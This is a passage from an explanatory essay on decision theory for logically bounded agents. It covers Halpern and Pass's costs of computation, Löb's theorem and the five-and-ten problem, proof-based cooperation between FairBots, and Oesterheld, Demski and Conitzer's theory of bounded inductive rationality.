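Suppose Watson at first considers only the sentence as a whole and gives it a 10 per cent chance of being true. If he had to decide immediately, he would buy the ticket, with an average gain of £5. But he can also think about the sentence, which Elga and Rayo treat as another option with its own expected utility. If Watson is sure that thinking will give him the answer, he expects to buy the ticket only if the sentence is true. His average gain is then 10 per cent of £95, or £9.50, so thinking is worth up to £4.50 to him. He works out that the first part amounts to S and the last part to W, while the middle part denies that both are true. The sentence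 is therefore a contradiction, so he declines the bet.

One objection is that this turns mathematical ignorance into ignorance about words. Frege accepted early set theory's assumption that every condition determines a set, and his mistake was about sets, not about English or German. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief is a pattern across all of an agent's situations, and the pattern can be about sets even if the doubt in each situation is about sentences. Their account is enough for many decisions, even if this reply doesn't satisfy a philosopher of language. Watson, for example, needs to know how likely the ticket is to pay, and whether it pays depends on whether the sentence is true.

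### Paying for computation

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, also treat thinking as something an agent chooses, but they explicitly account for the effort it takes. The agent chooses a program instead of an answer, and the agent's utility depends on the program's output and complexity. Complexity could mean running time, memory use or how hard the program is to think of. The agent may be unsure of the output and the running time, although both are mathematical facts. To allow for this, Halpern and Pass use impossible states like Hintikka's, including states in which a composite number is prime.

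In one of Halpern and Pass's examples, someone wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. Halpern and Pass expect many people to pass unless the answer is obvious. But someone who wants to maximize average winnings should pass only if neither answer has a probability above 50.05 per cent. If the number is drawn at random from those below 2^40, they can say "not prime" without calculating anything and be right about 96 per cent of the time. Passing makes sense if the number was picked so that both answers are about equally likely, or if the person could not afford to lose $1,000. Even when the answer is hard to compute, the right choice depends on how probable the agent thinks each answer is.

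Another of their examples involves a secret number from 1 to 1,000, locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the secret is worth $1 million. On the usual definition, information is valuable if it changes the probabilities of events that matter to the agent. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change the probability of any secret number, so by that definition it is worth nothing. But it reduces the number of combinations to try from 2^40 (about a trillion) to 2^20 (about a million). If the agent has time for 2^20 attempts, its chance of opening the safe rises from about one in a million to certainty, and the expected value of trying rises from about 95 cents to $1 million.

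This approach penalizes an agent for computation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) contrasts it with work that doesn't penalize computation but limits how much an agent can do, typically by modelling it as a machine with finitely many internal states. A fixed limit on proofs is an example of the second approach. Penalizing computation has the same difficulty as Gaifman's suggestion that an agent weigh the effort of computing, because the agent must estimate in advance what further computing would achieve.

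*Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which applies the same framework to games, acknowledges that calculating the probabilities may itself take substantial computation, and that it is then unclear what the optimal decision is for an agent that doesn't have them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that Halpern and Pass still use probability to model the results of unfinished computations, even though a bounded agent's estimates can't be expected to obey the laws of probability.

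Even Elga and Rayo's weaker rules can be too strict. Someone about to be dealt a playing card may correctly assign a probability of 4/52 to "it is an ace", 13/52 to "it is a heart", and 1/52 to "it is the ace of hearts". The rules then require exactly 16/52 for "it is an ace or a heart". Elga and Rayo concede that a person who gives a slightly different figure may still be reasonable by ordinary standards.

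### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

Watson's problem was that he was supposed to know too much about logic, but an agent can also go wrong by knowing too much about itself. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a five- or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. The explanation of how it can go wrong depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

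According to Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it also proves φ. We can derive this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ".
2. Add not-φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves "PA does not prove φ".
3. PA fails to prove φ exactly when adding not-φ creates no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
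4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. So PA and not-φ together are contradictory, which means that PA proves φ.

Now suppose the agent is a program that knows its own code and follows these instructions:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
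2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

The agent may not take the ten, even though it gets the value of whichever bill it takes. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y and takes the five.
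2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In classical logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true as well.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This argument uses only the agent's code and the payoffs, so PA can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

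A real proof search has a limit, so this argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch later proved. That version implies that the agent takes the five whenever its search limit is high enough.

The agent loses $5 even though it has no false beliefs. P is provable in PA, true in every model of PA and true in N, so the agent is right by all three standards. Its mistake is to treat "if I take the ten, I get nothing" as a prediction of what would happen if it took the ten, when the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the ten.

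An agent could instead consider every proof about its payoffs, starting with the shortest, and choose the action with the higher payoff according to those proofs. In this problem it would take the ten, because the proof that the ten pays $10 is very short. However, Demski and Garrabrant point out that rewriting the payoff rule in an equivalent but more complicated form makes that proof longer while hardly changing the length of the misleading one, so the agent may find the misleading proof first.

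Using probabilities doesn't always help. The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the ten is the probability of both divided by the probability that it takes the ten. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, this is 0/0, which is undefined. A little doubt about its own behaviour makes the probability defined, but not necessarily sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left and believes that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly because a damaged agent does many things badly, and this expectation may be the only reason it turns left.

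### Doing whatever one can prove one won't do

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a LessWrong post, gives a remedy that it credits partly to Vladimir Nesov. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which recommends doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to.) The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has a device that can tell it whether any given sentence has a proof. It proceeds as follows:

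1. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that PA proves the agent will get if it takes that action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If PA ever proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, the agent would take it, and PA would have proved something false. Since everything PA proves about N is true, this never happens for any action. PA can prove from the payoff rule that the agent gets $10 if it takes the ten. If PA also proved "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing", it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, so it can't prove that sentence either. The agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the ten.

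The post applies the same method to Newcomb's problem. One box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1 million only if a predictor expects the agent to take the second box alone. Here the predictor runs the agent's program, so PA proves that taking only the second box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000, and the agent takes only the second.

The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the ten, but PA cannot prove that it doesn't take the five. By the completeness theorem, PA therefore has a model in which the agent takes the five. This is false in N, so the model is non-standard. In that model, the agent's first step makes it take the five because a non-standard element counts as the code of a proof that it won't. When the agent proves what would happen if it took the five, it proves what happens in every model of PA in which it does.

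In this problem, taking the five has the same payoff in the non-standard models as we would expect in reality. But we could change the payoffs so that the ten-dollar bill becomes worthless if PA proves that the agent won't take it.

1. One can use Löb's theorem to show that PA proves "if the agent takes the ten, PA proves that it doesn't".
2. So in every model of PA in which the agent takes the ten, the bill is worthless, and PA proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing".
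3. PA also proves that the agent gets $5 if it takes the five. The agent therefore takes the five.
4. PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would then have taken it. So the bill it left behind was worth $10.

The agent has judged a real option by what happens in non-standard models. It can't fix this by considering only the standard model, N. The agent takes just one action in N, so every statement of the form "if the agent takes the other action, then X" is true there, whatever X is. Truth in N therefore can't be used to work out what the other action would lead to. Provability can, but only through non-standard models that may differ from reality in ways that affect the payoff. The agent also needs a device that no program can replace, so a bounded agent might at best approximate this one.

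### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also help an agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the standard prediction is that both will defect.

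In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One of his programs cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code makes both defect.

A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does. But two such programs never finish when they face each other, because each has to simulate the other, which in turn has to simulate the first, and so on forever.

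Critch's FairBot searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each search seems to depend on the other succeeding first, so one would expect both to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none initially gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

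The two programs cooperate if k is large enough. We can see why by ignoring the limit and letting φ be the statement "both programs cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and φ is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and the programs find the proof and cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had studied idealised agents of this kind in 2014, but those agents could search through proofs of any length, so no computer could run them.

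Provability matters here because truth alone wouldn't settle the outcome. Suppose each program cooperated exactly when it was true that the other did. This rule would allow both to cooperate or both to defect. If each program instead cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other does, the only possible outcome is that both cooperate.

Critch extends the argument to limited searches. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose the proof system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, under certain conditions, the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

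- The system must be able to describe any computable function, write large numbers compactly (as in binary), and define abbreviations.
- The limit f(k) must be computable and grow quickly enough. Writing k takes about log k characters, and proving that a proof exists may take more characters than the proof itself. The limit must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of what this takes for proofs of about that length.

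Critch expects that, in a well-designed system, the number of characters needed to prove that a proof exists is roughly proportional to the proof's length. If so, any limit that grows faster than log k is enough, and FairBot's limit, k, grows much faster than that.

The result also covers programs with different code, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof that the other does. Each program's search limit must include an allowance that grows quickly enough with the length of its opponent's code. A comment or a different programming language therefore no longer prevents cooperation, as it did in Tennenholtz's example. The theorem establishes that some threshold exists but gives no value for it, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular pair of programs will cooperate with the computing power they have.

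Critch argues that FairBot can't get 3 instead of 2 by defecting at the last moment, after its opponent has found a proof that FairBot will cooperate. The opponent cooperates only if it can find such a proof, and none exists for a program that defects at the last moment.

### Judging policies by their rewards

An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem many times could try both bills. Demski and Garrabrant discuss making an agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It would then learn that taking the ten-dollar bill yields $10. But the result of an unpredictable action can be a poor guide to what happens when the agent acts that way as a rule. For example, suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The agent might go unpunished if it stole once at random, but the interviewer would reject it if its code showed that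 it was the kind of agent that steals.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also have agents learn from experience, but without requiring random choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It compares itself with a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

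- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendation. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, suppose taking the ten-dollar bill gives a reward of 1 and taking the five-dollar bill gives 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the ten and predicts a reward of 1. Its prediction is correct whenever the agent tests it, so the agent never gets the evidence it would need to keep rejecting the hypothesis. The agent's estimate of its reward must therefore be 1 from some point on. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, its average reward must approach 1, which is possible only if it takes the ten almost every time. This argument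 doesn't use the sentence "if I take the ten, I get nothing".

The same reasoning handles a problem that a logically omniscient agent can't solve. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what its program will choose, so it knows what each option pays, but it can't choose the better one because whichever option it takes, the other pays more. The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues describe learns to take the first option almost every time, because the hypothesis "take the first option and expect 1/2" always predicts the payoff correctly.

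Like a logical inductor, the agent also learns to bet sensibly on facts it can't calculate. Suppose it can repeatedly choose between a known amount and a payment equal to a binary digit of π that is too remote to calculate. If no hypothesis or testing schedule within its limits can predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises any amount below 1/2, such as 0.49, will do better on average than it promised. The agent therefore comes to value the digit at 1/2, and chooses it only when the known amount is less than 1/2.

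Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction before every decision.

1. Give each hypothesis a small allowance. In round n, for example, hypothesis i might receive 1/(n × i²).
2. Let each hypothesis bid the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation.
3. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward.

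A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer win auctions. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can eventually bid again. But the allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so the allowances can't keep the agent's estimates too high forever. This resembles the market in logical induction, except that the hypotheses bet on rewards instead of sentences. The agent generally needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but only slightly more.

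Two agents of this kind can also learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play in which each gets more on average than it could guarantee by its own choice. Defecting guarantees 1, so these patterns include both agents always cooperating, which pays each 2, and both cooperating in only a tenth of the rounds and defecting in the rest, which pays each an average of 1.1. These agents can therefore learn to cooperate but may not, whereas FairBots with a high enough limit are certain to cooperate the first time they meet.

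This theory doesn't require coherent beliefs about logic. An agent can meet both conditions without assigning probabilities to sentences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors approach. The theory's guarantees also depend on the agent facing decisions repeatedly. The agent need not value a bet on a remote digit of π at 1/2 when it first sees one, and Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory of this kind could determine the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. Watson has to decide once, before noon, and a rule that allows any finite number of mistakes does not require him to read the note.
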